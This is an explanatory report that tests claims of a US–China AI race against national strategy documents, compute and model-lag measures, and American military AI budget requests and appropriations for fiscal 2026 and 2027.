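# Testing national AI race claims against data on spending, compute, talent and publications

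## What an AI race claim asserts and how it can be tested

Politicians, companies and analysts often describe artificial intelligence (AI) as a race between nations, above all between the United States and China. An AI race claim is any statement that nations compete for AI leadership, that a named rival is ahead or catching up, or that a plan will put a country ahead. Governments now make such claims in formal documents. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025, subtitled "Winning the Race", starts from the premise that "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". Four months later, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14363* (2025), which launched the Genesis Mission, a federal programme of AI for science, and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. In September 2026, he played down the need for his administration to check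 AI because he worried about ceding America's edge over China, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

The accuracy of race claims matters because, as that last remark shows, officials use them to decide how much regulation a country can bear. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argued in September 2026 that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China allows. Qian quotes this argument in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer.

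### Reaction, position and delivery

Official statements usually combine several claims. In the Action Plan, the White House observed that American energy capacity had stagnated since the 1970s while China rapidly built out its grid, and called for America to change course. It also wrote that America "currently is the global leader" in data centre construction, computing hardware and models, and called the plan a "roadmap to win the race". Each of these claims needs its own evidence. A reaction claim is that rivals are speeding up in response to each other. A position claim is that one country is ahead, or that another is closing in. A delivery claim is that announced plans will produce or preserve a lead.

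A reaction claim needs more support than growth in both American and Chinese spending. Both could grow because the same technical advance made AI more profitable everywhere, with neither side paying much attention to the other. Evidence of a reaction would show one side's spending departing from its earlier trend after the other side moved, the extra money going to the field in which the rival had moved, and spending easing when the rival eased. Growth on only one side would count against the claim, as would growth that follows customer demand regardless of what the rival does. James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in Washington, argues that the competition is mostly commercial, with dozens of private firms pursuing profit.

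The Action Plan's passage on the grid is therefore good evidence that American officials cite China as a reason to build, but weaker evidence that any particular power station was built because of China, since companies would want the electricity for their data centres anyway. Chinese leaders have used different language in public. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Public talk of racing or cooperation is not enough to establish whether one country is reacting to the other.

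Claims about which country is ahead look easier to check, but those made in 2026 conflicted. In June, *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that two senior members of Congress, Brian Mast and Jim Banks, had voiced concern that China was eroding America's lead. In July, *Trump vows to keep US ahead of China in AI* (IANS, 2026) reported that the president had declared the United States well ahead. In September, *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) reported that the United States had outpaced China in model capabilities, research and citations, and quoted a scholar who called the gap between the two countries' models "narrow and fragile".

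These statements can all be true, because being ahead is a level and catching up is a rate. Whether a follower is catching up also depends on whether the gap is measured as a ratio or a difference. Suppose a leader has 100 units of some resource and a follower has 20, and a year later they have 200 and 50. The follower is catching up if the gap is measured as a ratio, which has fallen from 5 to 4, but is falling further behind if it is measured as a difference, which has grown from 80 units to 150. Evidence can count against a position claim only if the claim specifies a measure, a date and a method of comparison.

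A number in an AI race claim is useful only when it is clear what it measures. In late November 2026, Arora's *Trump praises Jensen Huang as 'the greatest'* quoted the president as saying "We're 10 years ahead of anybody because of that chip", referring to chips from the American designer Nvidia. Qian, looking at general tests of what AI models can do, puts China "always months behind". Both claims could be sincere, since Trump has hardware in mind and Qian has finished models in mind. The ten-year figure could be tested by recording when a Chinese company first sells, in quantity, a chip that matches a given Nvidia chip, and counting the years between the two chips. That test would not show how far apart the models are.

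A delivery claim is a forecast, and it can fail in several ways. The money may not arrive, or it may buy little. A country may carry out its plan in full and still fall behind a rival that did more. It may also gain a lead that it would have had without the plan, because private firms were going to build the same data centres anyway. This last possibility is the hardest to exclude, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the plan.

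Few race statements include a test as clear as the one in the White House order on the Genesis Mission. In it, Trump told the Secretary of Energy to seek to demonstrate an initial version of a national AI platform for science within 270 days, which meant by 21 August 2026, and to report every year on its operating status and on "measurable scientific advances". But the order is "subject to the availability of appropriations", meaning that it can use only money that Congress provides, and Scientific American noted at the time that it had no defined budget while federal agencies were seeing massive cuts to research funding.

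### Compute, chips and frontier models

Much of the evidence on position and delivery concerns computing power, so a few terms need explaining. A modern AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Developers set the parameters by training the model. During training, a computer processes huge amounts of text, images or other data and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the model's outputs. Training consists almost entirely of simple arithmetic, and specialists measure it by counting the operations. A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one such operation, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal places.

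Compute is the computing power available for training and running AI systems. Most of it comes from AI chips, which carry out thousands of arithmetic operations at once, while an ordinary processor handles a few. Engineers measure a chip's speed in floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, can perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> of the operations used in AI training each second. Analysts often convert chip counts into "H100-equivalents" so that they can add up different types of chip.

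FLOP measures an amount of computation, as kilowatt-hours measure energy, while FLOP per second measures capacity, like the kilowatts of a power station. Dividing the FLOP a training run needs by the FLOP per second of the chips gives the time it takes. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on 100,000 H100s, with a combined capacity of 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second, would take a million seconds, or about twelve days, if every chip ran at its rated speed. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and at a third of the rated speed the same run takes about five weeks. A count of installed chips therefore gives an upper limit on what a country can do with them, and the country also needs compute to run its trained models for users.

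A frontier model is an AI model at or near the best performance available at the time, so a frontier model of 2024 was an ordinary one by 2026. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, and often express the gap between two countries as a lag, the time it takes one country's best model to match a score that the other's reached earlier. The lag can change while the gap in points stays the same. If both countries' best models gain 12 points a year and the follower is 6 points behind, the lag is six months. If progress doubles to 24 points a year and the gap stays at 6 points, the lag falls to three months.

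### From declaration to use

Race claims draw on evidence from very different stages of the path between a speech and a capability. Six stages are worth keeping apart.

| Stage | What exists at that point | Where the evidence lies | Why the next stage may not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared | A sum or target that a government or company has announced | Speeches, strategies, press releases | Nobody provides the money |
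| Appropriated | Money that a legislature has made legally available | Budget laws | The agency leaves it unspent or spends it late |
| Spent | Payments to suppliers and staff | Government accounts, company filings | High prices and delays leave little to show |
| Inputs | Chips in place, researchers at work, papers in print | Chip sales, site images, staff and publication records | Chips stand idle, or researchers work on other problems |
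| Model performance | Scores of a country's best models | Benchmarks and independent tests | Few organisations put the models to work |
| Use | Military or economic effects | Surveys of firms, productivity data, records of operations | |

The table fits government programmes best. A company needs cash or lenders rather than an appropriation, but the planned investment in its forecasts is still a declared sum. Chinese government guidance funds are state-backed investment funds that announce a target size and then seek public and private money to reach it. They may stay between declaration and spending for years.

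A claim can be right about a country's resources but wrong about the advantage they give it in AI. China generates about twice as much power as the United States, which people often cite as a reason it will win. Qian accepts the total but disputes the conclusion, because industry takes almost two-thirds of Chinese consumption and power is of no use for AI without advanced chips and memory, of which China has far fewer. Similarly, Chinese companies and agencies may collect a great deal of data, but Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, platforms such as WeChat keep their content closed to outsiders, and the laboratories of both countries largely train on the same, mostly Western, internet.

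Qian argues that people go wrong by "mistaking ambitions as achievements, resources as useful capabilities, and examples as the whole landscape". In the table's terms, the first error treats a declaration as a result and the second treats an input as performance. However, Qian asks only whether China could overtake the United States during a deliberate American slowdown. An input that makes little difference over that period, such as cheap power, could matter much more over a decade in which China also learned to make better chips.

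It is just as uncertain whether a lead in model performance brings a lead in use. Many observers say that America has slightly better top models but that China is better at putting AI to work. The former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd said in October 2026 that China was many steps ahead in putting AI to use. A *Foreign Affairs* article, summarised soon afterwards by the Azerbaijani news site Minval Politika, argues the opposite. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and freely available model in early 2025, the press reported that hospitals, state firms and local governments were adopting it rapidly. Within months, analysts found that adoption was shallow and slow, mostly on self-contained machines that were not connected to the institutions' other software. Small hospitals that tried the model lacked the information systems needed to supply it with data. The article adds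 that American companies use cloud computing more than twice as often as Chinese ones. Some of this evidence measures readiness for AI rather than its use, so it weakens confident claims that China leads in adoption but does not settle which country leads.

Lewis makes the same complaint about power in general in his CEPA essay, writing that discussions of AI tend to start with the technology and jump to national power, skipping the many steps in between. He also warns that there are so many statistics, and so little agreement on which matter, that a careful selection can support almost any story. Keeping the stages apart limits this somewhat, because declared spending can then be compared only with declared spending. Later stages also affect earlier ones. Revenue from use pays for the next round of chips, and knowledge leaks to rivals, who may then need fewer inputs to reach a given performance.

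### Arms race, technology race, finish line

"Race" has several meanings, and evidence that supports one may be irrelevant to another. An arms race, as the political scientist Michael Wallace defined it, requires comparable rivals whose military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry. Most AI spending is not military, which is one reason Lewis rejects the phrase. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026) raises a broader objection, with essays by diplomats, economists and security scholars who dispute that AI is a contest in which one country's gain is another's loss.

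Lewis adds that older arms races had simple measures, since anyone could count battleships or missiles to see who led. The "missile gap" shows that even missiles could be hard to count. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, American politicians and officials warned that it would soon have far more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the danger in 1960. The forecasts relied heavily on what Soviet factories might be able to produce, because analysts could see little of what the Soviet forces had deployed. American Corona satellites began to return photographs of Soviet territory in August 1960. In September 1961 a National Intelligence Estimate, the joint judgement of the American intelligence agencies, put the Soviet force at between 10 and 25 launchers, which meant the gap favoured the United States. Pascal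 and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, likened American anxiety about China's AI to the fear of the Soviet Union in those years and of Japan in the 1980s. The missile gap shows the risk of treating an estimate of what a country could build as a count of what it has, though it does not show that today's fears are wrong.

In a technology race, countries and companies compete to make better products and to earn more from them, and second place is still worth having. A lead is a matter of degree and can change hands repeatedly. The White House's *AI Action Plan* page describes a stronger version, in which "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards" and reap the benefits. One could test this claim that size brings lasting advantage by checking whether other countries adopt the standards and systems of the largest producer.

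In a race to a single finish line, only the order of arrival counts. The US administration used this model when it said that America must win "Just like we won the space race", as quoted in Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to ‘win AI race’* (2025). A landing on the Moon marked the end of that race. On 4 December 2026, Trump told reporters that whoever wins the race for superintelligence wins outright, according to AiF's *Трамп назвал микрочип самым мощным оружием в мире* ("Trump called the microchip the most powerful weapon in the world"). Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than people at almost everything, but there is no agreed test for its arrival. Pascal and Hwang had raised the same problem seven years earlier, when they asked what exactly the countries were racing toward.

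*The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) argues that the contest is first-past-the-post for the United States and China, but that every other country can obtain AI good enough for its purposes without building frontier models and would waste its money by trying. Späth's evidence for the second claim is that open-source models, which anyone may download and run, have repeatedly closed the gap to the frontier within months. This evidence is in tension with the first claim. If a rival can reach the same level a few months later, being first decides the contest only if those months are enough to make the lead permanent, for example because the leader uses its AI to speed up its research faster than the rival can follow. A lead that widened after some threshold would support the first claim, but so far the gaps Späth describes have closed.

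## National strategy documents and the language of racing

A government's AI strategy records what its officials want from the technology and whom they regard as competitors, so it is a natural place to look for evidence of a race. Political scientists collect these documents, draw up a list of categories and mark each passage that fits one, such as those that present a rival's gain as a loss for their own country. They can then compare governments and check how closely the documents match the idea of an arms race.

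### Arms race or innovation race

Stefka Schmid, Daniel Lambach, Carlo Diehl and Christian Reuter made the most direct comparison in a 2025 article in the journal *Geopolitics*, reading 34 strategy papers from the United States, China and the European Union (EU). A German summary by Schmid, Diehl and Reuter, *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* ("The dangerous image of the 'AI arms race'"), lists the four features they examined: who gains and loses, who takes part, what motivates them, and what they take AI to be. The strategies they cite date from 2017 to 2021, before ChatGPT was released and before the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022.

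In a textbook arms race, each state acts as a single unit, seeks security, builds weapons and loses whenever its rival gains. The strategies of China, the United States and the EU fitted this model only partly. All three wavered between treating AI as a contest with losers and as a source of gains for everyone, although the United States kept measuring its success against others. Each described a network of ministries, companies and universities. China directed its network from above, the United States credited the free market, and the EU emphasized regulation and liability. Their goals included growth and prestige as well as security. Chinese documents mentioned AI weapons, including "killer bees", but all three governments wrote about AI mostly as a general technology for economic or social change.

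The four researchers conclude that these documents describe a "geopolitical innovation race", in which networks compete for technological dominance and also cooperate. The cooperation part of this description is weaker, since PEASEC, their research group in Darmstadt, acknowledges in *Arms Race or Innovation Race?* that governments rarely use the opportunities they have to cooperate across borders. The category also fits almost any mixture of rivalry and cooperation. Only strategies that treated AI purely as a weapon, or purely as shared science, would clearly have counted against it, and few governments write such strategies. The study gives good grounds for rejecting "arms race" as a description of the texts, but weaker grounds for preferring "innovation race" to, say, ordinary commercial competition.

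A later study found signs of sharper rivalry. In *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)*, Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach (2026) reconstructed how each power, in its story about AI, describes the world, the role of others and its own aims. They expect the race between the United States and China to intensify, with the EU largely a bystander that hopes to write the international rules. In a pilot for this work, *Narratives of "Tech Wars"*, Lambach, Landwehr-Matlé and Oppermann (2023) had considered a spiral of mutual threat very unlikely, partly because official language about AI was becoming more sober. The pilot had coded only Chinese documents, so the difference may reflect the wider range of documents in the later study as well as a harder tone. Lambach is an author of all three studies, so they do not confirm one another as independent work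 would.

### How the arms race story arose

*(K)ein „AI Arms Race“?* (Diehl and Lambach, 2022) traces the events that made the phrase "AI arms race" popular. Around 2014 the Pentagon began discussing a "Third Offset", a search for technologies that would preserve America's military advantage. In March 2016 the AI program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, and in October the Obama administration published a report on the future of AI. China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a national AI plan in July 2017. Many observers saw it as a response to both events, and its drafters modeled it on the American report. American officials then described the Chinese plan as a "Sputnik moment", and in 2018 the Pentagon opened a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center that drew on Chinese examples.

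This sequence gives some support to the claim that the two countries were reacting to each other, since officials on each side borrowed from the other's plans. But AlphaGo would probably have impressed Beijing even without a White House report, and Diehl and Lambach count technical progress among the causes. Borrowing an idea for a strategy or a research centre is also a much smaller step than raising spending because a rival did.

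Diehl and Lambach reject the label "arms race" for the contest as a whole. They argue that military AI budgets were too small for an arms spiral, that AI is a component of weapons rather than a weapon, and that private companies and scientists who work across borders do much of the research. They do see elements of a real arms race in autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. They also accept that superintelligence could set off a general arms race, but in 2022 they thought it was still far away. That part of their argument has aged worst, because after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, senior officials in Washington grew increasingly concerned that far more capable AI might arrive soon. That belief could drive governments to arm even if it is wrong.

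### Commitments and targets

American officials still cite China's 2017 plan most often as proof of a race. In it the State Council acknowledged a gap with developed countries and set out to close it in stages and make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. In August 2025 the State Council launched AI Plus, a programme to spread AI through industry, public services and daily life. The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* of April 2025 concentrates on infrastructure. All the sums in the table are declared spending or industry forecasts.

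| Document | Targets with a number or date | Aims without an agreed measure |
|---|---|---|
| China's 2017 plan | Core AI industry worth over 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030 | Some world-leading technologies by 2025; world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030 |
| China's AI Plus (2025) | Over 70% uptake of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and over 90% by 2030 | An "intelligent" economy and society by 2035 |
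| US Action Plan (2025) | No headline figure; a list of actions for federal agencies | Global dominance in AI |
| EU Action Plan (2025) | €200 billion of investment, including €20 billion for up to five very large computing sites; data centre capacity at least tripled in five to seven years | Leadership in AI |

A target with a deadline can still be hard to measure. In 2030 China could claim to be the primary centre of innovation by counting papers, patents or companies, while its critics pointed to the best models. Numerical targets can also be ambiguous. The size of the "core" AI industry depends on which companies statisticians include, and whether uptake has reached 90% depends on whether a person who has tried an AI agent once counts as a user. Lambach and colleagues found both measurable and vague targets in the 15 Chinese documents they coded. Officials promised preliminary research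 on more than 20 technical standards by 2021, which an outsider could count, but also "notable advances" in AI by 2023, which almost any result would satisfy.

The American plan is easier to check action by action than as a whole. The White House told agencies to remove regulatory barriers, speed up approval of data centres, discourage state AI laws and buy more AI, especially for the military. An auditor could check whether each agency did so, but that would not show whether America was closer to dominance. On the day the plan was released, Leicht complained in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* that the "vague banner of race victories" hid a lack of clarity about what Washington and Beijing wanted to achieve.

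The EU's goal of tripling data centre capacity is the clearest target in the table because engineers can measure capacity in megawatts. However, the Commission needs private companies to do most of the building.

### Whether China is running the same race

Many American officials believe that China is trying to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, before the United States does. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published by Transformer, which covers AI policy, argues against this in detail. The State Council did not mention AGI or superintelligence in its AI Plus plan, whose most urgent aims were economic growth and easing demographic problems. In the five-year plan of March 2026, the government promised only to "explore development paths" for general AI. China's main economic planning agency compares AI to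 the steam engine and electricity. Most importantly, the government has made no concerted move to bring computing power under central control, a step that a state-led AGI project would require.

The absence of AGI from AI Plus proves little, because a programme for spreading existing technology has little reason to discuss it. The failure to centralise compute is better evidence because it concerns what the government has done. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes Chinese policy as consistent since 2017 but now broadening from developing AI to spreading it through the economy.

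China's focus on deployment may reflect limited chips and capital rather than what its leaders want, and it could change if Chinese chipmakers caught up. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that with fewer advanced chips and less capital, Chinese laboratories would be unwise to stake everything on ever larger models. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise attributes the different direction of Chinese developers to industry constraints as well as Beijing's priorities. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI, and officials who helped to write a 2018 white paper on technical standards wanted China's AI industry to "seize the lead" in global competition. Deployment could also help to pay for a later attempt to build frontier models, and the government would hardly describe a secret programme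 in a public plan.

Transformer answers the point about companies by noting how little they invest. Zhipu raised around $2 billion from private funding and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. But this compares a start-up with one of the world's best-funded laboratories and leaves out what Alibaba and other large Chinese companies spend from their own revenue.

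The contrast with America has also become less sharp. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", meaning American chips, cloud services and models. By that definition, China's emphasis on deployment puts it in the same race. The Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* traces the race concept to Western ideas of winner-takes-all capitalism, but Lambach and colleagues quote Chinese officials calling AI a new focus of international competition and claiming a leading role. The documents support the view that China wants to lead an AI-based economy, but give much less support to the view that it is organising a national sprint to AGI. Späth, who sees a first-past-the-post contest between the two powers, could accept this and still argue that whichever country reached decisive AI first would gain the advantage, whatever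 its plans.

### Who promoted the race story

Diehl and Lambach argued that the threat of losing to China benefited American politicians, military planners and technology executives by bringing them money and attention. They singled out the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank with close ties to the defence industry. Its former chief executive, Robert Work, helped originate the Third Offset and later helped Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, lead the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. In 2021 the commission warned that America was not prepared to compete in AI and called for much more public spending.

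Transformer extends the account to companies that wanted lighter regulation. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate in 2018 that restricting uses such as facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign against SB 1047, a California bill on safety testing, warning that the bill would let China take the lead. When the Trump administration asked for advice on its Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, pressed for a larger Pentagon budget to counter China and won large contracts in the same period.

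Other promoters of the race narrative had different aims. Some researchers and officials wanted to deny China advanced chips because they believed the first country to build AGI would gain lasting dominance. Nvidia, which sells the chips, cited the same rivalry to argue that America wins by exporting them. Because both sides used the narrative, it cannot be the invention of one lobby, and it gives little guidance about which policy to choose.

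People with a financial interest in a claim can still be right, but their interest is a reason to check the claim against other evidence. Zuckerberg's warning about Chinese competitors looks reasonable after DeepSeek's success in 2025, even if it did not justify the rules he wanted. Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an AGI "Manhattan Project", but one of them later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, told Congress that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, a figure that can be checked against estimates of Chinese public spending.

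The critics have connections too. Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly Open Philanthropy, also funded two of the research organisations that shaped the Biden administration's chip controls. One of its co-researchers, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had warned about the rhetoric of an AI race as early as 2018. The critics' strongest argument, which does not depend on anyone's motives, is that race claims can be partly self-fulfilling, because officials who believe a rival is racing have a reason to speed up. A Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai complained that the opening line of the American plan had made it harder to argue for safety measures in China.

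### Strategies as evidence

Governments write strategies for an audience, so the texts show most reliably how officials want to present their aims. They also show which problems officials connect with AI and, sometimes, how they see their rivals, though this takes interpretation. Lambach and colleagues found almost no direct mention of the United States or the EU in the Chinese documents and had to infer from context whom phrases such as "major developed countries" meant. Officials may therefore be thinking about a rival even when they rarely mention it.

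The choice of documents can decide the result. Spill's *How countries write their AI futures* describes an analysis that sorts national strategies into four types. The United States falls into the growth-oriented group based on its 2025 Action Plan, but the administration's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would put it elsewhere. Using only documents from Washington, Beijing and Brussels also builds a contest among great powers into a study's design. Researchers at the Bennett School in Cambridge (2026), who analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, accept that the competition exists but argue that framing it around two countries hides the work most of the world is doing on shared problems.

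Reading more strategy documents would not reveal how much a government spends, how many chips it has or how good its country's models are. A government's language can also fail to match its effort. According to Diehl and Lambach, the first Trump administration sharpened its language about AI competition with China while it cut federal money for AI research.

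## Military AI budgets and the test for an arms race

A claim that two countries are in an arms race is a claim about how fast they are raising military spending, so researchers can check it against budgets. The hard part is deciding whether to count all military spending or only spending on AI, and whether to use the amounts requested by the government, approved by the legislature or finally paid out. For the United States in 2026, these choices lead to very different answers.

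### Wallace's definition

Michael Wallace's 1979 article "Arms Races and Escalation" defines an arms race as abnormally fast growth in the military spending of comparable rivals. The rivals must also shape their defence policies largely around each other, and growth with domestic causes does not count. Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and thought that growth in an arms race exceeds 10% and can reach 20 or 25%. Spending doubles in about sixteen years at 4.5% annual growth and in about three years at 25%.

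Wallace tested whether arms races make war more likely. For each of 99 disputes, he calculated how fast each side's military spending had been growing beforehand, smoothed the figures over time and multiplied the two rates. Two rivals whose spending each grew at 4% would score 16, and two at 10% would score 100. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race by this measure, 23 escalated to war, compared with 3 of the other 71. Sample (1997) recounts in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* how critics attacked both the index and the choice of disputes. Multiplying the rates also means that a country whose spending grew at 40% and a rival whose spending grew at 5% would score 200, even though the rival's growth is normal.

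### Scharre's test in 2021

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Paul Scharre (2021) applied Wallace's definition to AI and concluded that there was no AI arms race. He works at the Center for a New American Security, the think tank that Diehl and Lambach accused of promoting the race story. Scharre accepted that the United States and China were roughly comparable and competing with each other, but he thought the arms race claim failed on spending. Bloomberg Government, a research service, had estimated that the Pentagon put $5 billion into AI research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7% of a budget of more than $700 billion. Private companies spent far more, but mostly on products that were not weapons, so including their spending would have made the word "arms" harder to justify.

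Wallace measured the growth of total military spending, while Scharre measured the share that went to AI in a single year. If the Pentagon had doubled its spending on AI research the next year, from $5 billion to $10 billion, its total budget would have risen by only 0.7%. The small share therefore shows that AI could not have pushed American military spending past Wallace's threshold, but not whether spending on military AI was growing at an abnormal rate, which is what many people mean by an AI arms race. To answer that, Scharre would have needed comparable figures for at least two years, and for China as well. He acknowledged that even one year was difficult, because AI is a general-purpose technology and nobody can count AI systems as they count ships.

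Scharre thought the competition could be dangerous even without an arms race, and its risks do not depend on spending growing by more than 10%. He preferred to call it a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less secure, so they respond in kind. Each side might automate more of its forces to keep pace with the other until commanders could no longer control the speed of a battle. Armed forces that believe they are racing might also skip tests. Under schedule pressure, the V-22 Osprey aircraft programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

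### What the Pentagon requested

American budget documents have changed since Scharre wrote. The Pentagon's request for fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, was the first to give autonomous systems their own section. The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion in that section, according to DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*. Most of the money was for drones, and about $1.2 billion was for software that lets different machines work together. It also asked separately for $3.1 billion to defend against enemy drones.

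The request for fiscal 2027, which the Pentagon published in April 2026, was far larger. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) reported that officials asked for $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and the logistics to support them. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which the Pentagon set up in 2025 to find and test autonomous systems, received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. The fiscal 2027 request for the group was up to $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much.

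That ratio is a poor measure of how fast American work on autonomous weapons is growing. Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting budget chief, called the group a "pathfinder" and said the armed services would carry out many of the programmes themselves. A new office's budget can rise enormously when officials route money through it, even if much of the work would otherwise have been funded through the Army, Navy or Air Force.

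The totals of $13.4 billion and $53.6 billion are also less comparable than they look. The breakdown in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) shows that the later figure includes several things that the earlier one left out. (The Department of War is the administration's second name for the Department of Defense.)

| Purpose | Fiscal 2026 request | Fiscal 2027 request |
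|---|---|---|
| Drones and other uncrewed vehicles | $12.0 billion | $16.9 billion |
| Software and control systems | $1.2 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Defence against drones | $3.1 billion, counted separately | $14.4 billion, inside the total |
| Logistics in contested areas | Not in the breakdown | $13.5 billion |
| Personnel, training and exercises | Not in the breakdown | $4.3 billion |

If only the first two rows are compared, the request rose by about 60% rather than quadrupling. This may understate the change, because the fiscal 2027 column leaves out drones in the Pentagon's regular budget. The software row comes closest to AI in the ordinary sense, and it nearly quadrupled, though from a small base and under headings that do not match exactly. Much of the rest would pay for airframes, containers, leased sites and interceptors. Some of these would work with little or no AI, so the total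 is a poor measure of military AI spending.

The Pentagon's largest explicit request for AI was $46 billion for "sovereign AI infrastructure", meaning mainly government-owned computing centres, some close to military commands around the world, and portable computers for troops in the field. With two smaller AI items, the request came to $48.9 billion, or 3.4% of the $1.45 trillion that the Pentagon wanted. That is almost five times the share that Scharre reported for fiscal 2020, but the comparison is limited because he counted research, while most of the new money would buy computing capacity. Still, if Congress provided the money, Scharre's argument that military AI is too small to matter would be much harder to make.

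### What Congress provided

Congress normally funds the armed forces with discretionary money, which comes from annual appropriations bills. For fiscal 2027, the administration also requested $350 billion of mandatory money for the Pentagon, which would come from other laws. This included all of the $53.6 billion for drones and autonomy and the $46 billion for AI infrastructure. The administration hoped to get the money through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need. Republicans had used reconciliation in July 2025 to add about $150 billion for defence.

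Lawmakers from the president's own party objected. In June the House Appropriations Committee approved its regular defence bill with $1 billion for the DAWG and called the reliance on reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. That $1 billion matches the difference between the $54.6 billion requested for the group and the $53.6 billion of mandatory money, so the committee appears to have approved the regular part of the request in full. In November the Republican majority on the Senate committee offered an additional $3 billion. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists this under a total of $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them.

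The Senate Appropriations Committee also moved into its regular bill nearly $69 billion that the administration had wanted as one-time money. It set aside $40.6 billion for multiyear contracts to build missiles and other munitions. The committee argued in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that factories will expand only if they can expect steady orders, which a single infusion of cash cannot provide.

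The larger sum became less likely over the year. In July the House passed a budget resolution, the first step in reconciliation, that allowed $60 billion for defence instead of $350 billion, and the Senate's draft contained the same figure, according to *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In November John Thune, the Senate majority leader, still called it an "open question" whether Republicans could pass a large defence bill before Democrats took control in January, according to CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question"*. Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path* reported that Russell Vought, the White House budget director, later acknowledged that reconciliation was probably a dead end but still hoped to reach $1.5 trillion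 through "different vehicles". Chris Coons, the Democrat in line to chair the Senate's defence spending panel, expected a total "closer to a trillion", Defense Daily reported.

Congress had therefore provided none of the $53.6 billion when Vought spoke. The armed forces were operating under a stopgap law, which Defense Daily said would expire on 11 December. CSIS says such laws continue the previous year's funding and normally bar the Pentagon from starting new programmes or raising production rates. They also leave out programmes that Congress had funded through reconciliation. The Pentagon has set milestones for a new Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, though support for it in Congress looks weak.

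### How fast total spending is growing

Wallace's test requires a growth rate for the whole military budget, which depends on the starting point. The White House (2026) said its $1.5 trillion request was $445 billion, or 42%, more than the 2026 total, which implies a base of $1.055 trillion. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) covered only the Defense Department and compared a request of $1.45 trillion with $1.01 trillion, a rise of 44%. Most of the difference between the two totals is nuclear weapons work at the Department of Energy. The Office of Management and Budget's presentation is confusing because it prints the increase for the department alone beside the $1.5 trillion for all national defence.

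Both bases include one-time reconciliation money from 2025. The 2027 figure also depends on whether one counts the $350 billion in addition to the $1.15 trillion of regular funding. The White House's *Rebuilding Our Military* (2026) describes the $1.15 trillion as a 28% increase over the previous year's regular funding. Appropriators in both chambers have come close to the regular request.

| Comparison for all national defence | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 | Growth before inflation |
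|---|---|---|---|
| Full request against all 2026 money | $1,055 billion | $1,500 billion | 42% |
| Regular money against all 2026 money | $1,055 billion | $1,150 billion | 9% |
| Regular money against regular money | About $900 billion | $1,150 billion | 28% |

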